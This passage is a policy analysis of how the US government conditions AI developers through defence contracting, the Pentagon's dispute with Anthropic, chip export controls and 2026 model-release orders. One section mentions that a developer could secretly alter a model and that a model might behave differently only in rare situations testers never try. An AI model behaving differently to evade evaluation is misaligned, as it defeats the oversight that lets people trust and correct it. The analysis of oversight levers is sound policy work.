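The department's main reason for the pause was cost. It said certification was forcing innovative companies out of defence work and cited research by the SBA, which estimates that outside certification costs a small firm about $593,800. A supplier that earns 10% on its defence sales would need $5.9m of them to cover this, or $3.9m to cover self-assessment. A firm with defence sales between those figures could therefore afford to stay only if it were allowed to assess itself.

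But a supplier that assesses itself still bears about two-thirds of the estimated cost. The controls were already compulsory, and certification would only have made suppliers show that they had them. A firm that cannot afford certification may never have installed the controls. If so, it is really objecting to the standard, which the department has kept.

The assessor's fee is a small part of the total. PreVeil, which sells security software to contractors, puts it at $30,000 to $50,000 for a small or medium-sized business. The fee is this high partly because every assessment requires a team of three, however small the company. Allowing smaller teams for smaller firms would be a more targeted fix than dropping the outside check. The Cyber AB, which accredits assessors, defends private assessment but also supports cutting unnecessary costs and duplicate documents. Its members would lose most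 if the programme ended, so its support for changes is more informative than its defence of the programme.

### Paperwork and security

Davies also argued that "Compliance doesn't equal security" (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*). A certificate shows the state of a company's security on the day of the assessment, but attackers keep changing their methods. The programme protects documents but does not cover the machines on a factory floor, where an attack could stop a supplier making weapons parts. The department had also marked its own sensitive information inconsistently, which left suppliers unsure what they had to protect.

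These reasons support checking more often and checking more things, but they only weakly support going back to self-assessment, because a self-reported score is also a snapshot, and a less reliable one. The assessors asked Davies how the government would now prove that suppliers follow its policies, and she said the department still had to resolve this. Katie Arrington, a former chief information officer of the department, makes a similar case in *CMMC Works. Now let's sharpen it* (2026), and thinks this is the wrong time to loosen the standard. Government-led assessments could fill some of the gap, depending on how many suppliers the department picks and whether suppliers can predict who will be next.

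The department received more than 1,100 responses to its review, and Davies said that over half favoured the pause. This is not strong evidence that the pause was right, because most respondents were probably companies that would have had to pay, and, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy, the department had said it would use their answers to "definitively reduce compliance and cost burdens." In late October the task force outlined several short- and medium-term steps, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026).

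Some suppliers are still pursuing certification despite the pause. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* reports that most respondents to a survey by Redspin, an assessment company, already had a Level 2 certificate or were still working towards one. Companies that answer such a survey are probably keener on certification than most.

Suppliers that paid early for certification now compete with rivals that waited and saved the money. If the department sets a new deadline, more suppliers will have reason to wait and see whether the department will enforce it. A government that wanted outside checks on AI developers could avoid this problem by making sure enough qualified assessors were available before it announced a deadline.

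## The Pentagon, Anthropic and the terms on which governments buy AI

While the Defense Department, or Pentagon, was trying to make its suppliers prove that they protected its data, it was also pressing one of them, the frontier AI developer Anthropic, to give up safeguards. Anthropic was willing to let the military use its Claude models for nearly everything except mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, meaning weapons that fire without human involvement. Early in 2026 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop both limits or lose far more than its contract. Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon declared it a risk to the military supply chain.

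### Two limits and a new contract term

The Northern District of California is one of the two courts that have ruled on the dispute. Its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives a history that both sides largely accept. US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it for top-secret work. In July 2025 the two signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200m.

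Anthropic gave the military looser terms than its commercial customers. These terms allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, for example, but always ruled out the two disputed uses. The limits were only contractual. Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude to do, or alter a model or switch it off once the military had it.

This reverses the usual roles in the compliance test, because the government had made the promise and the firm had to trust it. If officials had broken the limits, Anthropic would almost certainly not have found out unless somebody told it. The limits still had some value, since most officials follow the contracts they work under, and an uneasy employee can cite a written term.

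In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and make Claude available to the department and its contractors "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept these two.

On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, turned this request into a general policy by instructing officials to include an "any lawful use" provision in any department contract for AI services. A supplier that accepts this provision cannot forbid any use that the law permits. The government's own lawyers initially decide what the law permits, so the supplier has to rely on them and on courts that may never hear about a secret programme. Anthropic was the only model-maker to refuse the Pentagon's standard, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting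 in court arguments* (2026).

### The ultimatum

Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. Hegseth praised Claude and called the company's concerns understandable, but said that many other Pentagon suppliers had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and stop it from working with the department, its partners or any other agency. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the designation implies that Claude is too risky to use, while invoking the Act implies that the government needs it.

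Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave those that needed time to replace it up to six months. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to defence.

OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply the Pentagon within hours. In a leaked memo to staff, Amodei dismissed the "safety layer" reportedly in that agreement as "safety theater". He was writing about a competitor during a dispute, so this is weak evidence of what OpenAI's terms achieve. But the deal meant that the Pentagon would still have an advanced model if Anthropic refused its terms.

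Hegseth signed the designation on 3 March. The next morning Emil Michael, the under secretary who was negotiating with Amodei, sent him new contract language and wrote that the two sides were "very close". They never reached an agreement, and the department told its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

### Who should decide how the military uses AI?

The Pentagon argues that elected leaders and the officers they command should decide how to fight, within the law, and that a private company should have no veto. NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the department says it does not intend to use Claude for either disputed purpose. But it does not want to have to ask a supplier's permission. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said in December 2025 that the department would have to call them in real time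 if it needed an exception. If that is accurate, it is the Pentagon's best practical argument, because a commander can't plan an operation that depends on getting a software company's approval by phone.

Michael also cited an episode in which an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive military operation. Media reports linked the episode to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object to the use.

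Anthropic accepts that the government makes military decisions. It justified its limit on autonomous weapons by saying that Claude was not yet reliable enough, given how serious a mistake would be. It justified its other limit, on surveillance, by arguing that AI makes possible new kinds of monitoring that existing law was not written to address. It also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

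The first reason is the stronger one for a supplier to give. A manufacturer usually knows better than its customer where a product will fail, and it is normal for an engine maker to refuse to approve an engine for loads it cannot carry. The argument about surveillance is more political, because the company would be making up for a gap in the law that Congress could close. A company still has the right to refuse to sell a product for a purpose it objects to, just as the buyer can go elsewhere. If the Pentagon had simply ended the contract, there would have been little to argue about in court.

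### Why Anthropic refused

In an ordinary purchase, a supplier that rejects the buyer's terms loses only the sale. The Pentagon's threat made refusal more expensive. Let B be the profit from the contract, X the profit Anthropic would lose if the government shut it out of other business, and p the chance that the government carried out this threat and the courts allowed it. The acceptance test then becomes

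C ≤ B + p × X

The agreement was worth at most $100m a year in revenue. Anthropic told the court that if the full ban stood, it would lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and other clients connected with the department, and that its 2026 revenue would fall by "multiple billions of dollars".

Suppose the ban would have cost Anthropic $3bn in revenue in a year and had an even chance of surviving in court. If we count all revenue as profit, which overstates the stakes, Anthropic should have accepted any condition that cost it less than $1.6bn. If only the contract had been at risk, that threshold would have been $0.1bn. Anthropic refused even though the threat made refusal 16 times as expensive.

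One explanation is that the cost C was very high, though little of it came from changing the product. Anthropic told the court that dropping the limits would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". It sells itself as a careful developer, and giving way would have shown later customers that it drops its limits under pressure. Its staff might have objected too. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, which suggests that some of the people whom AI companies compete to hire care about such limits.

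The company may also have doubted that the full ban would last. In March, government lawyers told the California court that contractors could go on using Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. This was a large retreat from Hegseth's announcement and made X much smaller. Anthropic told the public that the vast majority of its customers would be unaffected. A federal appeals court cited those statements in April when it refused to suspend the designation, as JD Supra's *Anthropic's Motion for Stay Regarding FASCSA Designation Denied by DC Circuit* notes. The reassurance is consistent with the estimate of billions, which assumed that Anthropic could do no business at all with federal agencies or defence contractors.

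The Pentagon had its own difficulty doing without Anthropic. In April, news outlets reported that the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, had begun using Mythos, a new Anthropic model. If the Pentagon keeps using a supplier it has banned, its next threat will be less credible.

### Two laws and two rulings

The Pentagon used two statutes to designate Anthropic, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. It filed both cases on 9 March.

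| | Section 3252 of the military procurement code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk it covers | An adversary sabotages or subverts a national security system | Anyone manipulates a product so that it fails to do what the department needs, as the court's majority reads it |
| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
| First ruling | 26 March: suspended the designation | 8 April: refused to suspend it |
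| Final ruling | 27 August: unlawful | 25 September: lawful, by two votes to one |
| Position in late November 2026 | Set aside | In force, while Anthropic seeks a rehearing |

The California court agreed that the Pentagon could choose any supplier it liked, but found that it had gone much further. Congress wrote section 3252 to guard against saboteurs, and the court saw no evidence that Anthropic was one. The government first argued that the company could secretly access a model already in use, then conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than similar AI models. The Pentagon had recorded no supply-chain concern about Anthropic before 2 March, and did not show what milder measures it had considered. The court concluded that officials wanted to make an example of a public critic, which violates the First Amendment. It also ruled that nothing in section 3252 let Hegseth stop contractors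 from dealing with Anthropic on unrelated work.

The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, applied the broader 2018 law in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department reasonably feared Anthropic might change Claude's design to stop it performing authorised functions. Huamani (2026) reports in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* that the decision lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude and bar its use in defence work.

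Anthropic's good intentions made no difference under this reading, because the majority looked only at what the company could do to the product. Anthropic cannot alter a model already in use, but this did not help its case because the Pentagon will want newer versions, which Anthropic trains. The majority also decided that the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its public views on AI.

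The two courts applied different statutes, but they also disagree about why the Pentagon acted. Hegseth's ultimatum supports the D.C. Circuit's view, because he demanded that Anthropic accept the contract term. Anthropic had also campaigned for AI safety for years without losing government work. The scope of the response supports the California court's view. The Pentagon could have stopped relying on Claude simply by not buying it, and barring its contractors from unrelated business with Anthropic would not have made any military system safer. In his memo justifying the designation, Michael also complained about Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Anthropic's refusal probably led to its exclusion, and anger at the publicity probably made the punishment wider.

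On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the September ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear it, because the D.C. Circuit has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are weak evidence for a forecast, but they show that the full court could reverse the September ruling.

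### When a safeguard counts as a risk

The D.C. Circuit's reasoning matters most for safeguards that developers build into a model. A contract term relies on the user to comply, but a developer can also train a model to refuse certain requests, which is one of the few limits that works without anyone monitoring how the model is used. Such training also fits the majority's description of a supply-chain risk quite closely, because the developer has designed the product not to do something the department may want.

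The government argued in a California court that Anthropic could secretly alter a future model to reflect its own moral and policy judgments, whatever the contract allowed. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new Claude model before approving it, and the court saw no explanation of why these tests would miss such a change. Testing reduces the risk but can't remove it, because a model might behave differently only in rare situations that testers never try. But by the same logic, the Pentagon could distrust any developer's model, including OpenAI's.

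Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought the 2018 law covers deception and subversion but not a supplier that openly enforces limits the government dislikes. She warned that, on the majority's reading, any company that replaced Anthropic would also have to agree to the secretary's demands or be treated as a national security threat. Trade associations told the California court that their members feared similar treatment. Cautious developers might now avoid defence work, which would leave the military with the suppliers least likely to object.

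A different government could use the broad definition to demand more protection. Models guarded so poorly that a foreign intelligence service could tamper with them would fit the majority's reading at least as well as Claude does, and the Pentagon could exclude their developer until it improved its security. The law gives the government a powerful threat but doesn't specify which kind of safeguard it should demand.

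### How far purchasing can reach

The Pentagon already imposes safeguards on the AI it buys. Anthropic had to pass an 18-month vetting to get its clearance. Claude needed security certification before agencies could use it with sensitive data, and each new version had to pass tests that Anthropic neither ran nor supervised. These tests are a much better check than the self-reported security scores of other defence suppliers, because the buyer examines the product itself and can refuse to install it.

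These requirements mainly protect the buyer. The Pentagon wants to know that a model will work as intended without leaking military secrets, and has less reason to pay for precautions that protect everyone else. The hiring rules for federal contractors helped people outside the government, but presidents had to order agencies to impose them. Officials who buy AI will probably not ask for general safety measures unless someone above them insists.

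Even then, the government's ordinary purchases give it little influence over a large developer. A company with $10bn in annual revenue might get $100m of it from government contracts. If it earns 10% more on that work than it could elsewhere, it will accept a company-wide safety condition costing up to $10m a year, or 0.1% of its revenue. If another $2bn of equally profitable sales came from government contractors, and the government could cut these off too, the company would accept a cost of up to $210m a year.

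Hegseth tried to use the second kind of leverage, and the California court found that section 3252 did not allow it. The 2018 law lets the Pentagon keep a product out of defence work, which gives it leverage somewhere between the two kinds. If Congress wanted contractors' business to depend on AI safety practices, it could pass a statute that defines the practices and sets out a procedure for disputing a finding. A company would then know what it had to do before it lost any customers.

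Conditions that apply only to the product are easier to obtain, but they leave out much of what a developer does. The Pentagon tests the model it is about to install, but not a more capable model that the developer has finished and uses only in its own research. It also does not check how the company protects that model from theft. Purchasing conditions do not bind a developer that sells nothing to the government, such as a foreign company or one that gives its models away. A developer that dislikes the conditions can avoid them by giving up its contracts, as Anthropic was prepared to do for the opposite reason.

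Purchasing is still a reasonable place to start, because the government can learn from a few suppliers which tests are informative and how much they cost. It could then include the best tests in a later rule covering every frontier developer.

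## Advanced chips: export licences and access to compute

A developer can turn down a government contract, as Anthropic did, and still build its models, but it cannot train a frontier model without thousands of advanced chips. The US government can restrict the sale of most of these chips. Since January 2025 it has attached many conditions to chips and to the federal land where companies want to house them. One measure, which lasted six months, required companies to cooperate in testing AI models for dangers.

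### Why compute is a promising lever

Developers build AI models from data, algorithms and compute. Anyone can copy data and algorithms and send them abroad at almost no cost, but a chip is a physical object that someone has to make, sell and ship. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, base their case for governing AI through compute on this difference. They identify four useful properties:

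- **Detectable:** large-scale training often needs thousands of chips in a data centre that uses a great deal of power.
- **Excludable:** a government or seller can keep chips away from a particular user.
- **Quantifiable:** officials can count chips and measure their processing power.
- **Concentrated supply:** a few companies dominate chip design, manufacturing and the machines that print the finest circuits.

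Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, compares chips with the goods controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting countries. Each of those goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. US export rules also cover many chips made in foreign factories that use American technology or equipment.

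Sastry and colleagues also describe the limits of this approach. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given result, and some specialised models could be dangerous even with little compute. Controls give companies a reason to evade them or find other suppliers. Monitoring could expose private data and trade secrets, so they recommend exempting small-scale computing.

Officials can also learn little about safety directly from a company's compute. If they know how many chips it has, they can estimate how large a model it could train, but not whether it will test the model properly. They still need a promise of proper testing from a company that can keep it.

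### Who can promise what

| Party | What it wants | What it can promise |
|---|---|---|
| Chip seller | To sell abroad | To limit sales, screen buyers or pay a fee |
| Data-centre operator | To buy chips | To guard them, report where they are and check who rents them |
| Foreign government | More chips for its country | To police smuggling and enforce the agreed terms |
| AI developer | To train large models | To test its models and hold back dangerous ones |

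The exporter usually applies for the licence, but only the developer can make the commitment that matters most for AI safety. A chip seller knows very little about the models its customers train. The government could still require the seller or the data-centre operator to refuse any developer without a safety certificate, much as it already requires them to screen for military users. This is simpler for companies that both develop models and run data centres, because a condition on their chips binds the developer directly.

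### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which licenses exports, published a plan for distributing advanced chips around the world. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) said the plan should ensure that "the world's AI runs on American rails", with corresponding security standards.

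BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) divided countries into three groups. Companies from the United States and 18 allies could get chips fairly freely within those countries. BIS would normally refuse licences for China and other countries under a US arms embargo. Every other country got a quota, to last until the end of 2027, of 790 million units of *total processing performance* (TPP), a measure of chips' calculating power. The H200, a powerful chip from the American company Nvidia, scores less than 21,000, so the quota would have covered at least 37,000 of them. A country could get up to double the quota if its government gave the United States suitable assurances.

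A data-centre operator could get far more by becoming a "validated end user". Its allowance in each approved country would rise from 633 million TPP in early 2025 to 5,064 million in 2027. The 2027 figure is more than six times the ordinary quota for a whole country, and BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) explains that the allowance did not count towards that quota. Operators from the United States and its allies could get a broader approval without this cap, but had to keep at least three-quarters of their AI computing power inside the allied group.

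In return, the operator had to:

- meet a demanding US government standard for cloud security, with an accredited outside assessor confirming this every year;
- vet staff, and have either round-the-clock guard patrols or an alarm system with a 15-minute response time;
- keep the weights of the most advanced models on dedicated devices and limit how fast data could leave them;
- report its chips to BIS twice a year and open its records and facilities to inspection;
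- get permission before training the most advanced models outside the allied group, or for companies based outside it;
- make sure that nobody used the chips for repression or human rights abuses.

This bargain was well designed in that the reward was large, an outsider checked security, and the allowance arrived in instalments. An operator that had used all of its allowance to date would have had 1,582.5 million TPP installed at the end of 2025. If it then broke the terms and lost its status, it would have forgone another 3,481.5 million, more than twice what it had already installed. The threat of losing status would have weakened in 2027, once the operator had received its whole allowance, because BIS had not yet set allowances for later years.

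None of these terms required anyone to test what a model could do. Security contributes to safety, since a thief who steals a model's weights can remove its safeguards. But a company could have trained a dangerous model in a secure data centre without breaking the rule.

The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, just before companies had to comply. BIS told its officers not to enforce the requirements due on 15 May and promised a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). Some of the strictest security terms would not have applied until January 2026. No one can therefore say how many operators would have accepted the bargain or kept to it. The administration instead negotiated over chips with individual governments, including those of Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

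### Federal land for data centres

The day after BIS released the Diffusion Rule, Biden signed an order that did include a safety term. The White House's *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025) told the Defense and Energy departments to each find at least three sites, if possible, where companies could build data centres large enough to train frontier models. The companies would pay the full cost, including market rent, and supply enough new clean power to run the sites. They would also have to follow security standards for the buildings, equipment and model weights.

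The safety term required any company that owned or ran a frontier data centre on federal land to sign a memorandum with the AI Safety Institute, the government body that tested advanced models, to "facilitate collaborative research and evaluations". The evaluations would cover national-security and other significant risks from any model that the company developed, changed, ran or stored at the site. A separate term required companies to help the government regularly assess the national-security implications of these models.

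This reached developers more directly than an export licence does, but it was a weak condition. A company had to cooperate with evaluations, but the order did not say what would happen if a model did badly. The two departments could also leave out any term that they thought inconsistent with national defence or the public interest. And a developer that disliked the terms could build on private land. Write T for the months that a federal site would save and m for the value of each month. The acceptance test for a company choosing between the two is then roughly

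C ≤ m × T + any saving on the site itself

If a federal site saved a company six months and each month was worth $100m, the company would accept conditions costing up to $600m more than those on private land. If the company already had a private site with power and permits, the federal site would save it almost no time, and the government could demand almost nothing. The order also required companies to find new clean power and pay for environmental reviews, and those costs would come out of the same $600m.

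President Trump revoked the order on 23 July 2025, about three weeks after the departments were due to choose the winning bidders. The White House order that replaced it, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), still offers federal land, and adds faster permits and possible loans, grants and tax incentives. But it drops the requirement to evaluate models, at a time when companies wanted sites and power badly enough that many would probably have accepted that safety condition.

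### Selling chips to China

Nvidia's sales to China show how much a seller will accept to keep a market. In April 2025 the Trump administration halted exports of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier US limits. Three months later it told Nvidia that sales could resume (Becher, 2025, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). On 8 December Trump offered to allow sales of the more powerful H200, and a comparable AMD chip, in exchange for a 25% fee to the US government (JD Supra, 2026).

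Suppose a chip costs Nvidia 30% of its selling price to make. After paying 25% of the price to the government, Nvidia would still keep 45% as profit. It should agree unless it could earn as much by selling the chip elsewhere or using the factory capacity for another product. A seller with such a profitable product can afford an expensive condition, and the government chose to take its share in cash.

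BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the policy into effect in January. BIS had previously presumed that it would refuse licences for such chips. It would now consider each application on its merits if the seller showed that:

- the chip was below set performance limits and already on sale in the United States;
- exports would not delay American orders or take factory capacity away from them;
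- total shipments to China would not exceed half of the number sold for use in the United States;
- the buyer would screen its own customers and keep out unauthorised remote users;
- an independent American laboratory would test a sample from each shipment.

The laboratory must have no financial interest in the sale and must test the chips in the United States. This check is stricter than the one Facebook's first assessor made, because the laboratory measures the product itself. But it confirms only that the chips are no more powerful than the seller claims.

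The testing requirement also helps the government collect a tariff on the chips. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, and the new licensing policy applies only to exports from the United States, so the chips have to pass through the US on their way to China. The government charges a 25% tariff when they enter the US, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) notes that the tariff uses the same performance thresholds as the export rule. The government probably taxes the chips on the way in because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

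Taking a share of each sale gives the government a reason to approve more sales. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. His motive is unclear. He had publicly defended the policy on grounds other than revenue, saying when BIS (2026) announced the rule that controlled sales would strengthen the American technology ecosystem. Still, a government that earns money from a licence will be more reluctant to revoke it, which lowers u in the compliance test.

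### When the buyer's government objects

The US government approved H200 sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but few chips arrived at first. In July Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). By then the main obstacle was the Chinese government, which wants Chinese companies to depend less on American technology.

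In August Beijing began granting import licences case by case. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that the United States was understood to have allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside the mainland. AsiaOne reports that by November about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong and several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each. Nvidia sold $2.4bn of these chips to China in the quarter ending 25 October, then stopped shipping them and has not explained why.

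If the 25% charge applied to the full $2.4bn, the government collected about $0.6bn in one quarter. That would pay for a lot of safety testing, but the government could not simply have asked for testing instead, because Nvidia can pay a fee by itself, while testing would have required Chinese developers to let outsiders examine their models. The developers might have considered the loss of secrecy much worse than a fee, and their government could have forbidden the testing.

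A deal of this kind therefore has to satisfy the seller, the buyer and both governments. James argues that the chips came too late for Nvidia because Chinese-made chips already dominated the market. The import limits suggest that this is only partly true. If Chinese companies already preferred domestic chips, Beijing would have had little reason to restrict the H200.

One of the ways Chinese companies can get around US export controls is to rent American chips in other countries instead of importing them. Washington has tried to close this gap as well. On 15 November, BIS (2026) issued a rule on such remote access, citing national security. The rule increases scrutiny of sales to third-party data centres abroad, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). It also adds licensing checks for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore,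 Thailand and Brazil, according to *U.S. Chip Rule Adds Licensing Checks for Five Countries and Data Centers* (EconoTimes, 2026).

| Measure | Main conditions | AI safety condition |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | Security, chip reports, limits on where companies train | None, apart from protecting model weights |
| Federal sites order, January 2025 | Clean power, security, full payment of costs | Cooperation with model evaluations |
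| Replacement order, July 2025 | Minimum size or investment, or official designation | None |
| H200 fee, December 2025 | 25% to the US government | None |
| H200 rule, January 2026 | US supply, volume limit, laboratory test, customer screening | None among the conditions BIS lists |
| Remote-access rule, November 2026 | Licences for more countries and some overseas data centres | None announced |

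The pattern partly reflects the law. Export controls exist to protect national security and foreign policy, so BIS could more easily defend a test for whether a model helps people make biological weapons than a general duty to develop AI responsibly. The pattern also reflects the government's priorities, since the January 2025 order shows that the government could ask for evaluations when it wanted them.

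These rules have also changed quickly. The Diffusion Rule lasted four months, the order on federal sites lasted six, and the halt on H20 sales lasted three. BIS can change export rules without the usual notice and public comment, which lets it act fast but makes its promises less reliable. A company that expects the next administration to drop a condition has good reason to delay spending on it, as defence suppliers did with security certification.

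### Licensing large training runs

Belfield proposes using chips to obtain safety commitments directly. Governments would let a company gather enough chips for a frontier training run only if it submitted to oversight. He starts from a threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations, a figure that governments were already using in 2024 to decide which models needed extra scrutiny. His plan would develop in four parts:

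1. Companies would notify the government before a large training run. Later they would have to submit a risk assessment, and eventually they might need approval to start.
2. They would meet increasingly strict security standards, with help from intelligence agencies at the highest levels.
3. Large data centres would report how customers use their chips, and auditors could inspect them.
4. Independent testers would evaluate each model, and regulators could stop its release.

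An international agency would then coordinate the national systems, and only countries that met its standards could import the most advanced chips.

The case for this is that it would affect very few companies. Belfield expects only five to ten companies to be able to afford frontier training, and each would do it once or twice a year. Testing would cost little compared with training the model. Waiting for approval could cost more, but if every developer above the threshold has to wait, none falls behind the others.

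The threshold itself is harder to defend. Better methods would undermine it, as they would a cap on training compute. If they halved the compute needed each year, a model that took 10²⁶ operations in 2024 would take a quarter of that in 2026 and escape oversight. Lowering the threshold would catch it, but would also bring in more companies. Belfield expects governments to raise the threshold over time so that it covers only the largest models. That is reasonable if the main danger comes from new capabilities, but less so if a capability remains dangerous once it takes little compute to achieve.

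*Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024) surveys the powers the US government already has and, like Mark and Scher, concludes that a full licensing system would almost certainly need new legislation. Export controls are among the most useful existing powers, but buying chips for a data centre in Texas is not an export. The United States can therefore impose conditions on foreign buyers more easily than on the American companies that build many of the most capable models.

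### What a developer could do without the chips

Under the acceptance test, a developer will refuse oversight if it can do nearly as well without American chips. One way to measure this is by how far behind it would fall. Let f be the share of a leading developer's compute that it could still obtain. Let G be the factor by which *effective compute*, meaning more chips and better methods combined, grows each year for both companies. The developer that refuses would then be behind by

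ln(1/f) ÷ ln(G) years

| Compute still available | Delay if effective compute grows 4 times a year | Delay if it grows 10 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| One half | 6 months | 4 months |
| One tenth | 20 months | 12 months |
| One hundredth | 40 months | 24 months |

A developer that could still obtain a tenth of the compute should accept a condition that slows it by two months, because refusing would delay it by at least a year. One that could obtain half might refuse a condition that slows it by five months if progress is fast. Better training methods shorten the delay that a given chip shortage causes, so they reduce the leverage that compute provides, even if nobody evades the controls. However, each month of delay may matter more when progress is fast, which would increase that leverage.

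The formula assumes that both companies learn new methods at the same rate. It also leaves out the chips that a developer needs to serve its customers. A company with a tenth of the compute would progress more slowly and sell less, so its outside option is probably worse than the table shows.

American developers have no good alternative to accepting conditions on chips, since a law could cover the chips they use at home and export rules could cover those they use abroad. Chinese developers can buy from Huawei, but China's AI data centres are still far smaller than the largest American ones, so many of them would lose a lot by refusing. But Beijing can refuse for them, as it did with most of the H200s. A condition that drives Chinese developers to Huawei would also give Huawei more revenue to improve its chips, making the threat of withholding American chips less effective a few years later.

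Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, further weaken the leverage that governments get from controlling chips. A company that cannot train a frontier model could start from a published one and add the abilities it wants with much less compute. Even the Diffusion Rule exempted the intentional publication of model weights. Oversight of large training runs would still cover the published model's original developer, as long as that developer depends on chips from a country that requires such oversight.

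Governments could probably apply a safety condition most practically through data-centre operators. A law could forbid operators to supply more than a set amount of compute to any developer without a current certificate showing that outsiders had evaluated its latest models. The limit would have to cover the developer's own data centres and all the compute it rents, as a cap on training compute would. Governments could approve new chips in yearly instalments to keep up the pressure. They would also need a way to check how the chips are used after delivery, and some researchers propose building such checks into the hardware.

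## Releasing frontier models in the United States in 2026

The laws that restrict chip exports also gave the US government a way to stop an AI developer from selling a finished model. In June 2026, the Commerce Department used these laws against Anthropic, three days after the company released its two most capable models. Anthropic took both offline. The department lifted the controls 18 days later, after the company promised to work more closely with the government on security. OpenAI was under no such order but held back its next model because the government asked it to.

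### A scheme that disclaimed any licence

In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model whose hacking ability worried the administration enough to start work on an executive order, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. President Trump signed the order on 2 June. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave officials 60 days to set up a scheme with three parts:

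- The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their hacking ability.
- A developer can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
- The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that organisations such as power companies can fix their software first.

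The order also states that nothing in this part authorises a compulsory licence to develop or release a model. An earlier draft had allowed the government 90 days of access. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, called the order's shorter period a minor win for the industry but noted a lasting fear that the voluntary system would become mandatory.

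The scheme is narrow because only hacking ability makes a model "covered". A model that could help someone design a dangerous biological virus would not be covered if it were no better than its predecessors at breaking into computers.

### Eighteen days in June

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | Trump signs the order |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to selected partners |
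| 12 June | The Commerce Department requires a licence before any foreign national can use either model; Anthropic shuts off both for everyone |
| 26 June | The department lets chosen US organisations use Mythos 5; OpenAI offers GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies |
| 30 June | The department withdraws the controls, and Fable 5 returns the next day |
| 9 July | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to the public |

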